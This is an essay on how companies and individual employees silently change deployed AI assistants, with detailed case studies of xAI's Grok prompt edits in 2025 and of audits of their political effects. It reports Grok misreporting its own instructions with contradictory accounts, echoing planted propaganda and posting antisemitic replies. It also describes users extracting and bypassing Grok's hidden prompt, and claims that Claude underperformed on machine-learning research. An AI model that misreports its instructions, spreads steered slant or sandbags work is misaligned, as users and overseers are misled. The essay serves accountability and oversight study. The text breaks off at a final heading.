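# How one company or one employee can change a widely used AI model overnight, and what guards against it

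## The ways a company can change a model that is already in use

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are online services built around large language models, programs that write text one fragment at a time. Hundreds of millions of people use them. The model runs on machines that the company controls, so a change there can reach every user without them having to install anything, and often without them noticing. Who can change what an assistant says, and how fast, depends on which part of the service they change. A company can step in at six places between a question and its answer, and these differ greatly in cost, speed and visibility.

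Most of what follows concerns default behavior, which is what a model does when neither the user nor an outside developer has asked for anything different. People who never open the settings menu get only the default behavior. A silent change is a change a company makes to the behavior of a deployed model without telling users.

Around the time of the November 2026 US midterm elections, a user opens the Claude app and asks for help deciding how to vote. This request can serve as an example throughout.

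### Text that the user never typed

The company's app begins every conversation with a system prompt, which is text that tells the model in ordinary English how to behave. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the text supplies current facts, such as the names of the company's products, and encourages certain behaviors. Someone can change the prompt by editing a document, and later conversations begin with the new version.

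Anthropic twice changed its instructions to Claude Opus 5 on voting questions without changing the model's name. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the company's public record for the model, contains three dated prompts. The July 24 prompt has no rule on candidates or voting, only a general caution about sharing opinions on contested politics. On October 30, four days before the election, Anthropic added rules telling Claude to treat all candidates and parties alike, to leave out critics' and supporters' arguments unless the user asked for a judgment, and never to answer a voting question by pointing people to the party or candidate associated with their background. On November 9, the company revised the rules to let Claude name a candidate who fits the views a user has described, but not name a party or fill out a ballot.

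A model can follow a prompt's instructions badly, but there is some evidence that they affect its behavior. When Anthropic tested Opus 5, the safety instructions in the app's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. The comparison was with the same model on the API (the interface outside developers use to send requests from their own software) without a system prompt.

Outsiders know little about who makes these edits. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly noted the many hotfixes in Claude's prompt and asked whether staff add them one at a time or test them in batches. At xAI, a single employee's edit changed Grok in February 2025.

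A company can also add text to a conversation already under way. The Opus 5 prompt lists six reminders that Anthropic may send the model when a classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories) flags something or another condition is met. In long conversations, the company attaches one of them to the user's message to keep the model following its instructions. Other text depends on which features are switched on. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who tracks these prompts, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending an abusive conversation that were not in its published prompt. The model attributed them to blocks of text that follow the core prompt. A model's account of its own input is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it publishes one version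 of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. Inserted text affects only the conversations that meet its trigger, so it is more targeted than a system prompt and harder for an outsider to find.

Next, software gathers material for the answer, such as web pages, uploaded files and notes from earlier chats. For a voting question, this material may matter more than any instruction, because Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May 2026 and a list of candidates from before then may be out of date. Anthropic tested whether its models search the web when asked about elections, using more than 200 prompts about the midterms in three variations each. Talk 650 KSTE's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026) reported that Claude would draw its voting information from Democracy Works, an American nonprofit. Switching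 to a new supplier of this information can change the facts in an answer without changing the model. Users can see only some of the material behind an answer, often including links to web pages. ChatGPT now also shows some of the saved memories and past chats it used to personalize an answer, as Neowin reported when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant.

### The choice of model, and the filters

Many ChatGPT users never pick a model because a router has picked one for them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals including when users switch models by hand, so its choices can change over time without anyone writing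 a new rule.

The company can also change the rules that decide which model answers a message. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that moved sensitive and emotional conversations to a different model, one message at a time. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement reprinted by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. Users who did not ask had little way to tell which model was answering. On October 3, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company began sending messages that showed signs of acute distress to a newly updated GPT-5 Instant instead of its reasoning models. Administrators of business and university accounts can also change the routing, using a setting that sends the router's reasoning requests to a smaller model.

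A company can also replace the standard model for everybody. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company began moving chats on its main paid plans to GPT-6 Sol on October 7, 2026, and GPT-6 Luna was due to start reaching the Free and Go plans the next day. "The model" has become a loose term because one product name covers so many components. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, observes that the public now counts the deployment machinery and safety mechanisms as part of the model.

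A company can also change a model's settings without changing the model itself. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning at its Standard and Light levels because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It also mistakenly shortened the Extended level, which people choose when they want more thought. OpenAI restored that level 25 days later, on February 4, and its notes record the January change under that date.

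Filters are classifiers that check messages on the way in or answers on the way out. A company can use one to block an answer, trigger a reminder, or send the question to another model. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sends questions on some topics, including cybersecurity, to Opus 5. Anthropic says in a notice included in the Opus 5 prompt that this happens in under 5 percent of sessions on average, and that the safeguards also catch harmless requests because it tuned them conservatively. Changing a filter's threshold takes little work and can redirect a great many conversations, but it cannot alter the wording or tone of an answer that passes.

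### The weights, and how training sets them

The model's own behavior depends on its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to a given input. In the first, general stage of training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Post-training then gives the model its manner and values and teaches it what to refuse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. The company takes the model from the general stage and trains it on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the training software gives them scores, called reward signals, and the company adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. OpenAI uses several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is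 correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules, and whether users like it. How much each signal counts affects how the finished model behaves.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how shifting the balance between correctness and user approval can change what training rewards. A user shows the model a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If correctness makes up 80 percent of the total and approval 20 percent, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.50. If the shares change to 40 and 60 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.62. Training then pushes the model toward flattery in similar conversations, and perhaps in others. This requires no written instruction to flatter users, so a reviewer who searched for one would find nothing.

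Changing the weights is therefore the least precise of the six methods. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but OpenAI's monitoring tools then detected a rise in content flags. Returning a deployed system to an earlier version is called a rollback.

Producing new weights also takes longer than writing a new system prompt. OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the first year after the model launched in ChatGPT. Restoring old weights is quicker than producing new ones. When OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025, it edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night as a stopgap, then took about 24 hours, starting on Monday, to restore the earlier version.

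Changes also differ in which products they affect. Anthropic's edits to its app prompts do not apply to its API, but OpenAI's February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant changed the style of answers in both ChatGPT and the API. Developers can guard against such changes by choosing a dated snapshot, which is a fixed version of a model with its own name.

Users can rarely tell which layer has changed. In November 2026 the developer Pietro Schirano complained that Claude models sabotaged machine learning research. In *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, Pearl (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade such answers at serving time, but had limited some AI research skills while training Fable 5.2. If so, the restriction was in the weights, and reading the prompts would not reveal it. It may have moved there from another layer,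 since the Opus 5 prompt of October 30 lists additional safety measures in Fable 5.1 for biology, cybersecurity and research on language models, and the November 9 version, which describes Fable 5.2, leaves out language model research.

Companies seldom publish who has permission to make which changes, or how long a routine change takes, so several entries in this comparison are estimates based on the skills and machines each kind of change requires.

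| Place | Cost of a change | Time to take effect | Precision | Who can usually make it | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Almost none | Minutes to hours | High on named topics, looser on tone | One employee with permission to edit | Nothing in the chat; some companies publish versions |
| Text inserted at run time | Low | Minutes to hours | High, and only where the trigger applies | Product or safety engineers | Usually nothing |
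| Context gathering | Low, or the price of a data supplier | Hours to weeks | High on facts, low on manner | Product team | Links and some memories |
| Router and model settings | Low for a rule, more for retraining | Hours to days | Coarse: another model, or more or less reasoning | Product team; sometimes a customer's administrator | The model's name, sometimes only on request |
| Filters | Low for a threshold, more for a new classifier | Minutes to weeks | Coarse, with false alarms | Safety team | A refusal or a switch of model, often unexplained |
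| Weights | High: training and testing | Weeks for new ones, about a day for old ones | Broad, with side effects | A team with access to the training machines | A new model name, or nothing |

The best-known early case is Google's image generator of February 2024. Google had tuned the feature, part of its Gemini app, to show a range of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained that the tuning failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and that the model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke" over the tool's pictures of historical figures. About three weeks after the launch, Google switched off all images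 of people. Raghavan did not specify which layer contained the tuning.

### Model specifications and system prompts

Companies also write model specifications, which describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called Claude's Constitution. Readers easily confuse a specification with a system prompt, since both are lists of rules in plain language. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, separates them by function. The model receives the system prompt as input before the user's first message. The specification describes intended behavior, and the company may or may not give it to the model.

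Editing a specification therefore doesn't change a model's behavior until someone applies the edit through training or a prompt. Behavior can change before the specification does. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a version of GPT-5 Instant with new training for conversations about distress, and it expanded the mental health guidance in its Model Spec on October 27. A model can also break a rule already in the specification, as GPT-4o did in April 2025 when it flattered users despite the Model Spec's explicit advice against it.

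One model can also run under several prompts. Chan notes that Grok 4's prompt for the chat service included an instruction to take a non-partisan viewpoint on certain loaded political questions, but its API prompt did not. The specification describes what a company is aiming for, but finding out what the model was told on a given day requires the prompt for that particular product.

### Three meanings of concentrated authorship

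Concentrated authorship means that very few people decide how a widely used model behaves. It can mean that one person can act alone, that one company can, or that few companies exist. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

An employee can change a deployed assistant alone if no colleague has to approve the change. The danger is greatest with the system prompt and other inserted text, because the whole change may be a few sentences. It is smaller with weights, because a training run normally involves many people and several rounds of checks. In 2025 OpenAI listed its checks as automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety tests and a trial on a small number of users. These checks do little to stop an owner or chief executive whom nobody at the company will overrule.

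A company acts alone when no one outside it has to consent, however many employees sign off. Even an internal approval process that works perfectly does not reduce the company's power to do this. Dozens of people may have reviewed Anthropic's voting rules, for example, but the published record shows no outside body that could veto what Claude would tell voters four days before an election.

The number of AI companies affects how much choice users have, but it doesn't determine how well each company controls changes to its model. A user who dislikes a change can leave only if a comparable assistant hasn't made the same change. In an industry of a hundred companies, many people would shape how assistants behave, but controls would be very poor if any engineer could rewrite their company's prompt at night. If there were only three companies, each with strict committees, the controls would be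 good, but a few dozen people would still decide how most assistants behave.

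## One employee's edit: Grok in February and May 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says someone changed the instructions of its Grok assistant without approval twice in the first half of 2025, the second time at about 3:15 in the morning. Grok is a chatbot that also has an account on X, Musk's social network, where it replies in public when users tag it. The February edit steered Grok away from sources critical of Musk, and users found it by reading the instructions. The May edit was obvious to users because it made the X account bring up South African racial politics in replies to posts about baseball and television.

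### February: a line in the search instructions

xAI released Grok 3 in the third week of February 2025, and Musk promoted it as "maximally truth-seeking". Some of its first answers embarrassed the company. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the model put Donald Trump first when users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, and it called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation. xAI dealt with the death penalty answers by adding a line to the prompt that kept Grok from commenting on such cases.

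On February 23 an X user going by Wyatt Walls posted another line from Grok's instructions: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Walls said in the post, which the Latin Times (2025) reproduced, that the line was in the part of the prompt that returns search results. Finding it took no special skill. eWeek reported that a user had asked Grok to print all the instructions it followed when looking for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X, and the line was in the list. Models sometimes invent such lists, but xAI confirmed the line the same day.

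The line affected which sources Grok used to answer. A user who asked about misinformation would get an answer based on the remaining sources, with no sign that Grok had left any out. The line was not always effective; according to VentureBeat, Walls briefly got Grok to bypass it and received an obscene tirade about what Musk and Trump post online.

Igor Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder who led its engineering, responded on X that an employee had pushed the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk "was not involved at any point". xAI never named the employee. Babuschkin said the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, and The Decoder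 reported the reversal on the day of Walls's post. It is unclear how long the line had been in place before then.

According to The Decoder, Babuschkin also said that reviewers had missed the edit before a larger update went live. The employee could still have made the edit without asking anyone, but if colleagues did look over the update, xAI had a review in place and it failed to catch one short sentence about the company's owner.

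Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should", because xAI leaves its prompts open for users to see. At the time, users could see the prompt only by asking Grok for it in the right way, and xAI found out about the employee's edit because a stranger happened to ask about it. The prompt also told Grok never to display it, which Babuschkin described as a precaution against the text appearing in answers by accident.

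### May 14: "white genocide" under every kind of post

The edit that xAI dates to 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14 concerned Musk's frequent claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are victims of a genocide. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, call the claim unfounded, citing South African police data suggesting that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that the motive is usually theft.

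One user asked how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered, then brought up "white genocide", farm attacks and "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song whose title refers to white farmers. Another user asked for an explanation of a post by Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite. Grok advised avoiding the game's Tilted Towers, then discussed South Africa. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok with a photo from a dog show and the words "is this true?" According to an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2025), the reply began by calling the claim of white genocide highly controversial.

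Grok hedged in many of its replies. In the HBO thread it expressed skepticism of "both narratives", and elsewhere it mentioned that South African courts had rejected the genocide claim. The edit made Grok bring up the subject but did not reliably make it take a side. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) reported that, in a thread about Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Grok wrote that it had been instructed to accept white genocide as real.

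Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* estimated that the replies went on for "a few hours", and The Daily Beast reported that most of them had been deleted by Wednesday afternoon. xAI said when the edit was made but not when it was removed. On May 15 Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder thought this might be a side effect of the same edit, which would mean the edit still affected Grok after the off-topic replies stopped. On May 19 it reported that xAI had not said whether the two were connected.

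xAI also did not say how many people received such replies. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people use the bot on X, sampled 452,045 Grok replies from March 7 to May 28, 2025, or about 5,400 a day. The full number must be higher, but even at the sample's rate, Grok would post more than 1,300 public replies in six hours, though not all of its replies on May 14 were off topic.

xAI did not publish the wording of the instruction, and the only candidate comes from Grok. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, got the bot to produce what it presented as its prompt, word for word. Landymore, in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*, reprints the text. It directs Grok to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to treat farm attacks and the song as racially motivated. Grok should acknowledge that the issue is complex, but should reflect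 this view in its responses "even if the query is unrelated".

Tufekci warned that Grok might have made up the text Tufekci obtained, with good reason, because Grok gave several incompatible explanations that week. Its answer to CNBC was that nobody had programmed it to promote the claim, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recounts, while its answer to Fortune was that its creators had explicitly directed it to. Another answer, in Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025), attributed the behavior to fine-tuning, which is extra training on a smaller set of examples. The text does match what the bot was doing. But Landymore noticed that Grok was citing users' posts and news reports as evidence of tampering, and a model with those complaints in its input can generate an instruction that fits them.

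### Why an instruction about one topic surfaced everywhere

The system prompt accompanies every request, so the model receives an instruction about South Africa even when the user asks about a shortstop's batting record, and it has to work out that the instruction doesn't apply. Models can usually do this because most rules include a condition. For example, a rule that begins "if the user asks about voting" rarely affects a conversation about soup.

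The May instruction seems to have had no such condition. xAI said the instruction "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". If Tufekci's text is close to the original, it also required Grok to raise the topic when answering unrelated questions, so the bot was doing roughly what it was told. Golbeck, however, thought someone had "hard-coded" an answer and by mistake made it come up far more often than intended. She pointed out that chatbot answers normally vary, but these kept making nearly identical points.

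Two researchers who spoke to 404 Media before xAI gave an explanation also suspected the prompt. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta reasoned that a careful change to the weights would have taken much longer and affected only relevant questions, while this change looked quick and haphazard. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech did not rule out two other explanations. Fine-tuning might have gone wrong and made the model apply a new pattern far too widely, or xAI might have amplified the concept inside the model, as Anthropic did in 2024 with a demonstration version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the question.

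Landymore also reports a more elaborate theory from Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta. Grok had mentioned a "Post Analysis" in several replies. Fraser guessed that a separate program with access to web and X searches wrote this analysis and passed it to Grok, and that the instruction had gone to that program. If so, asking Grok for its system prompt would not reveal the instruction. xAI later said that the edit was to "the Grok response bot's prompt on X", which fits the simpler explanation better but is too vague to rule out Fraser's. Under either explanation, added text was reaching the model along with users' questions.

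The February line came from the same kind of edit but was much less conspicuous, because it took effect only when a search turned up sources of a certain kind, and then it only left them out. If the May edit had applied only to questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have seen the result, and they would have had less reason to suspect anything. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* similarly argues that the edit was almost certain to backfire because the replies were irrelevant, and expects later interventions to be subtler.

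### xAI's statement and its three promises

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday, May 15, nearly two days after the edit, it posted a statement on X, which VentureBeat reprinted. The company blamed an "unauthorized modification" that broke its internal policies and values, and said that it had carried out a thorough investigation. Its existing review process for prompt changes, it wrote, "was circumvented in this incident". It made three promises: to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that "xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review", and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

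xAI had a review process, but because it could be "circumvented", it did not block an edit from going live. Babuschkin had said the system was sound in February, after an edit that nobody had approved. Eighty days later, one person could still change the prompt of one of the most visible bots on the internet without a second person's approval. The promised check addresses this gap directly.

xAI began publishing at once, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The instructions visible there on Thursday told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Publication lets outsiders look for a line like February's without having to coax it out of the bot. xAI invited feedback on every change but did not undertake to publish changes before they took effect, and readers depend on the company to post the text it is really using. In July Willison found that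 a line xAI blamed for a new failure was missing from the published history.

A company can also change a model's answers without changing its prompt. In April The Decoder had again asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X. Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer named Musk and Trump and called the matter inconclusive, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other control on the company's servers, but it had no proof, and a change in the sources Grok was finding might also have softened the answer. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about such controls too, but the May promises did not mention them.

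A monitoring team would probably have helped on May 14, when the edit went live before dawn in California and the bot was soon producing obviously wrong replies. It would have helped less in February, because an answer that omits certain sources looks like any other answer, and a person watching the feed would have had to know what was missing.

### What xAI left out, and the question of Musk

The statement did not identify who made the May edit. xAI also did not say how the edit got past review or, as Engadget noted, what happened to the people involved. Fortune asked who had the authority to give Grok such an instruction and had received no answer by publication. After the February edit, there had at least been a description of the culprit and a denial that Musk took part, but the May statement included neither.

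xAI did not say outright that an employee was responsible. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* noted this, and an early version of the Associated Press story, on the television station WAVY's site, says only that "someone" made the change. The version in Newsday says it was "an employee at xAI". That is a natural reading, since the company promised to stop employees from editing without review, but it is still an inference.

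Commentators also quickly inferred that the person responsible was Musk. Gizmodo set out the circumstantial case. On May 13 Musk had shared a video of roadside crosses that supposedly represented murdered white farmers. Users asked Grok whether this was true, and it replied that the crosses commemorated farmers of every race. The edit came the next day, in the middle of the night in California but at 1:15 in the afternoon in Qatar, where Musk's plane was about to land. Musk had also intervened in his products before. In 2023, after a post by President Biden drew more views than one of Musk's, he had engineers change what X users saw.

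This evidence gives Musk a motive and an opportunity, but many other people at xAI also had the opportunity. Gizmodo wrote that "we don't have proof" and suggested that workers who had seen Grok contradict Musk might have wanted to tilt it in their boss's favor. VentureBeat thought a disgruntled employee or a botched experiment was just as possible. xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification", which would be an odd description of an order from the owner, but the company had an obvious interest in an explanation that didn't implicate Musk.

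The promised mandatory review is the right fix if an employee acted alone, but it would do little if Musk asked for the edit, because the reviewers work for him.

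## Grok in mid-2025: edits that followed the owner's complaints

In June 2025, a month after xAI promised that employees could no longer change Grok's prompt without review, Musk complained on X about particular answers and promised to fix them. xAI then changed Grok's instructions at least four times between July 6 and July 15, and never called these edits unauthorized. On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, which xAI blamed on a separate software update.

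### From complaint to instruction

In mid-June an X user asked Grok about political violence, and Grok replied that more of it had come from the right than from the left since 2016. Musk called the answer a "major fail" and accused the bot of "parroting legacy media". Gold noted in CNN's *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot* that Grok had cited government sources, including the Department of Homeland Security. The answer was correct, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

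Within three days Musk promised an update that would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". He asked X users for training material that was "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". The replies examined in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) included claims that secondhand smoke exposure isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. About a week after the first complaint, Musk objected to Grok's reliance on the watchdog group Media Matters and the magazine Rolling Stone. Futurism reported that he told the bot, "You are being updated this week."

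Musk was talking about retraining Grok, but the first change outsiders could see was to its prompt. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told Gold that retraining a model from scratch to remove everything Musk disliked would take a lot of time and money and would almost certainly make the model worse. One of Gold's sources said that Musk's advisers had told him Grok "can't just be molded" to his point of view, and that he understood this.

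On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reports that the company added several lines to the public copy of the prompt at 7:01 PM Eastern time on Sunday. They included instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as the claims were well supported.

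The first line matches Musk's complaint about legacy media, and the second repeats a phrase from his June request. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, still thought it unclear whether Musk was driving the changes. The evidence is circumstantial but stronger than for the May edit, because Musk had said in advance that a fix was coming and xAI did not disown the result.

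Users soon reported more partisan answers. In one, Grok said that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the prompt explained the shift and that its new wording was more aggressive than the May version.

### The posts of July 8

On July 8, Grok began posting antisemitic replies on X. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in the Texas floods "future fascists", and Grok responded with remarks about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. Neo-Nazi accounts then got it to recommend a second Holocaust.

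xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day and switched the bot off at about 3:13 PM Pacific time. Shortly before then, Grok had blamed "an earlier model iteration" for its posts, which xAI's own account later contradicted. Musk's explanation the next day was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

### xAI's explanation and the published prompt

Late on Friday, July 11, xAI posted an apology and a technical account. xAI (2025) wrote that at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7 it had updated code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the model gets a request. The update was live for 16 hours and unexpectedly attached a block of old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. xAI said the underlying model was not the cause and its other Grok services were unaffected.

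To find the harmful instructions, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove parts of a system to see whether the behavior stops. It blamed three instructions: to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that together they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

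Much of this fits what outsiders saw. From 11 PM on July 7 to 3:13 PM the next day is 16 hours and 13 minutes. Czopek dates the Hitler posts to July 8, although the "politically incorrect" line had already been public for about 31 hours when the code was updated. An instruction to match the tone of a thread would explain why neo-Nazis got the replies they wanted, and it is consistent with Musk's remark about compliance. At least one of the attached lines, the "extremely skeptical" instruction, was old, since xAI had published it in May. The "tell it like it is" line is harder to trace because Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found it missing from the published history.

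xAI's account doesn't explain what Grok posted over the weekend. Between Musk's announcement on Friday and the new lines on Sunday evening, Grok told a user that Jewish executives dominate the major film studios and that critics see an influence on the studios' content. The code update came more than a day later, so it can't have been the cause. The July 6 lines can't have been either, unless xAI was using them before it published them. Grok may not have needed a new instruction at all. That same Saturday it also blamed weather service cuts by Trump and Musk for contributing to the flood deaths, which is hardly what one would expect from a bot newly adjusted to suit Musk.

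The statement also omits the July 6 lines, which NPR had identified as the apparent cause two days earlier. If the public copy was accurate, Grok was running on both sets of instructions for part of July 8, and the two together may have had a stronger effect than either alone. An ablation can miss a combined effect because removing an old line might stop the behavior even if the new lines were also necessary, and xAI reported no test of the new lines. The company's later actions don't settle whether the new lines contributed. It may have removed the "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday as a precaution while engineers were still looking for the cause, then restored it a week later because their tests had cleared it, or it may simply have wanted the line back.

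xAI did not explain how discarded instructions got into a live product less than two months after it had promised to review prompt changes. A rule about editing the prompt can easily miss a change to software that adds text to the prompt. The company said that it had since introduced additional pre-release processes, which suggests that the existing ones had not caught the problem. It had also promised round-the-clock monitoring in May. By its own account it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8, so the bot stayed on for at least three more hours.

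### The New York Times experiment

xAI kept editing after the bot came back. On July 11 it told Grok to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. On July 15 it restored an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" claims.

Grok's answer to one question changed soon after Musk complained about it. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favorite concern of Musk's, according to WUSF (2025). But a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions without any edit, so these two answers are weak evidence of one.

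In September 2025 Stuart Thompson and three colleagues at the New York Times published a more systematic test, *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*. They used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. They supplied the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, in effect recreating older versions of the bot. For comparison, they asked the same questions of "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without the public bot's editorial instructions.

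By July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted by the data visualization site FlowingData. The direction also changed between May and July. The German technology site heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the Hitler posts pushed the answers significantly to the left, and that xAI's later changes reversed this within days. On July 8, for example, Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders. With the July 11 prompt, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

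Grok also changed its answer to the question that had annoyed Musk in June, whether the left or the right had been more violent. With the May 16 prompt, it declined to say, for lack of "neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Without either prompt, Grok was much more neutral across the 41 questions, and its answers resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

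Replaying old prompts is a good way to isolate the effect of the instructions, because with the same model and questions, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the prompt. The comparison with Unprompted Grok supports The Decoder's view that much of the public bot's slant was an editorial choice. It doesn't show who made that choice or whether xAI wanted every effect, and Musk presumably didn't intend the leftward movement on social issues.

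A replay is less reliable as a record of what users saw. xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9, in the middle of the period. Running every prompt on one model would pair some prompts with a model they were never used with in public, but switching models partway would make it hard to separate the effect of the new model from that of the new prompt. A replay also omits the X posts the bot was replying to and any text xAI left out of the published prompt, such as the instructions it blamed for the bot's behavior on July 8. The violence question suggests that these differences matter, because if the May 16 prompt was still in use in mid-June, the replay did not reproduce the answer Musk had complained about.

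The number of questions also limits what the results can show. If answers to 21 of the 41 questions moved right and 14 moved left, the split is not very convincing by itself. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten, assuming each answer was equally likely to move either way. Even if all 41 had moved, a split at least as uneven as 27 to 14 would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. The stronger evidence is that answers on economic questions moved one way and answers on social questions moved the other. The Times also examined thousands of answers, which helps to separate a real change on one question from ordinary variation.

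*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes a formal way to make that separation. The researchers ask the same questions repeatedly before and after a change, convert the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and check whether the two sets differ more than they would if the answers were shuffled randomly between them. They tried this with Grok 4's published prompt and a version they had rewritten to favor a conservative Christian worldview. The test got all 50 comparisons right, including 13 in which the prompt had not changed. However, even a typing error in a prompt can trigger it, and it doesn't measure the political direction of a change.

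The wording of the questions affects how a model's politics appear. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that questions built from a template made GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 look systematically less neutral than questions written by a language model. This is a bigger problem for claiming that Grok is conservative than for claiming that it became more conservative, because the Times used the same questions throughout.

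Surveys of this kind can also miss changes that depend on who is asking. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) used scripted users who revealed their politics in small talk before asking about a political topic. Unlike Grok 3, Grok 4.3 did not adjust its answers on abortion to suit liberal users, but it still did so for conservative ones. Its average position stayed the same, so a single bias score would have missed the change. The comparison does not show whether a prompt or new training was responsible. Outsiders can rerun old prompts that xAI has published, but they cannot run old weights that the company has withdrawn.

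### Why Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions

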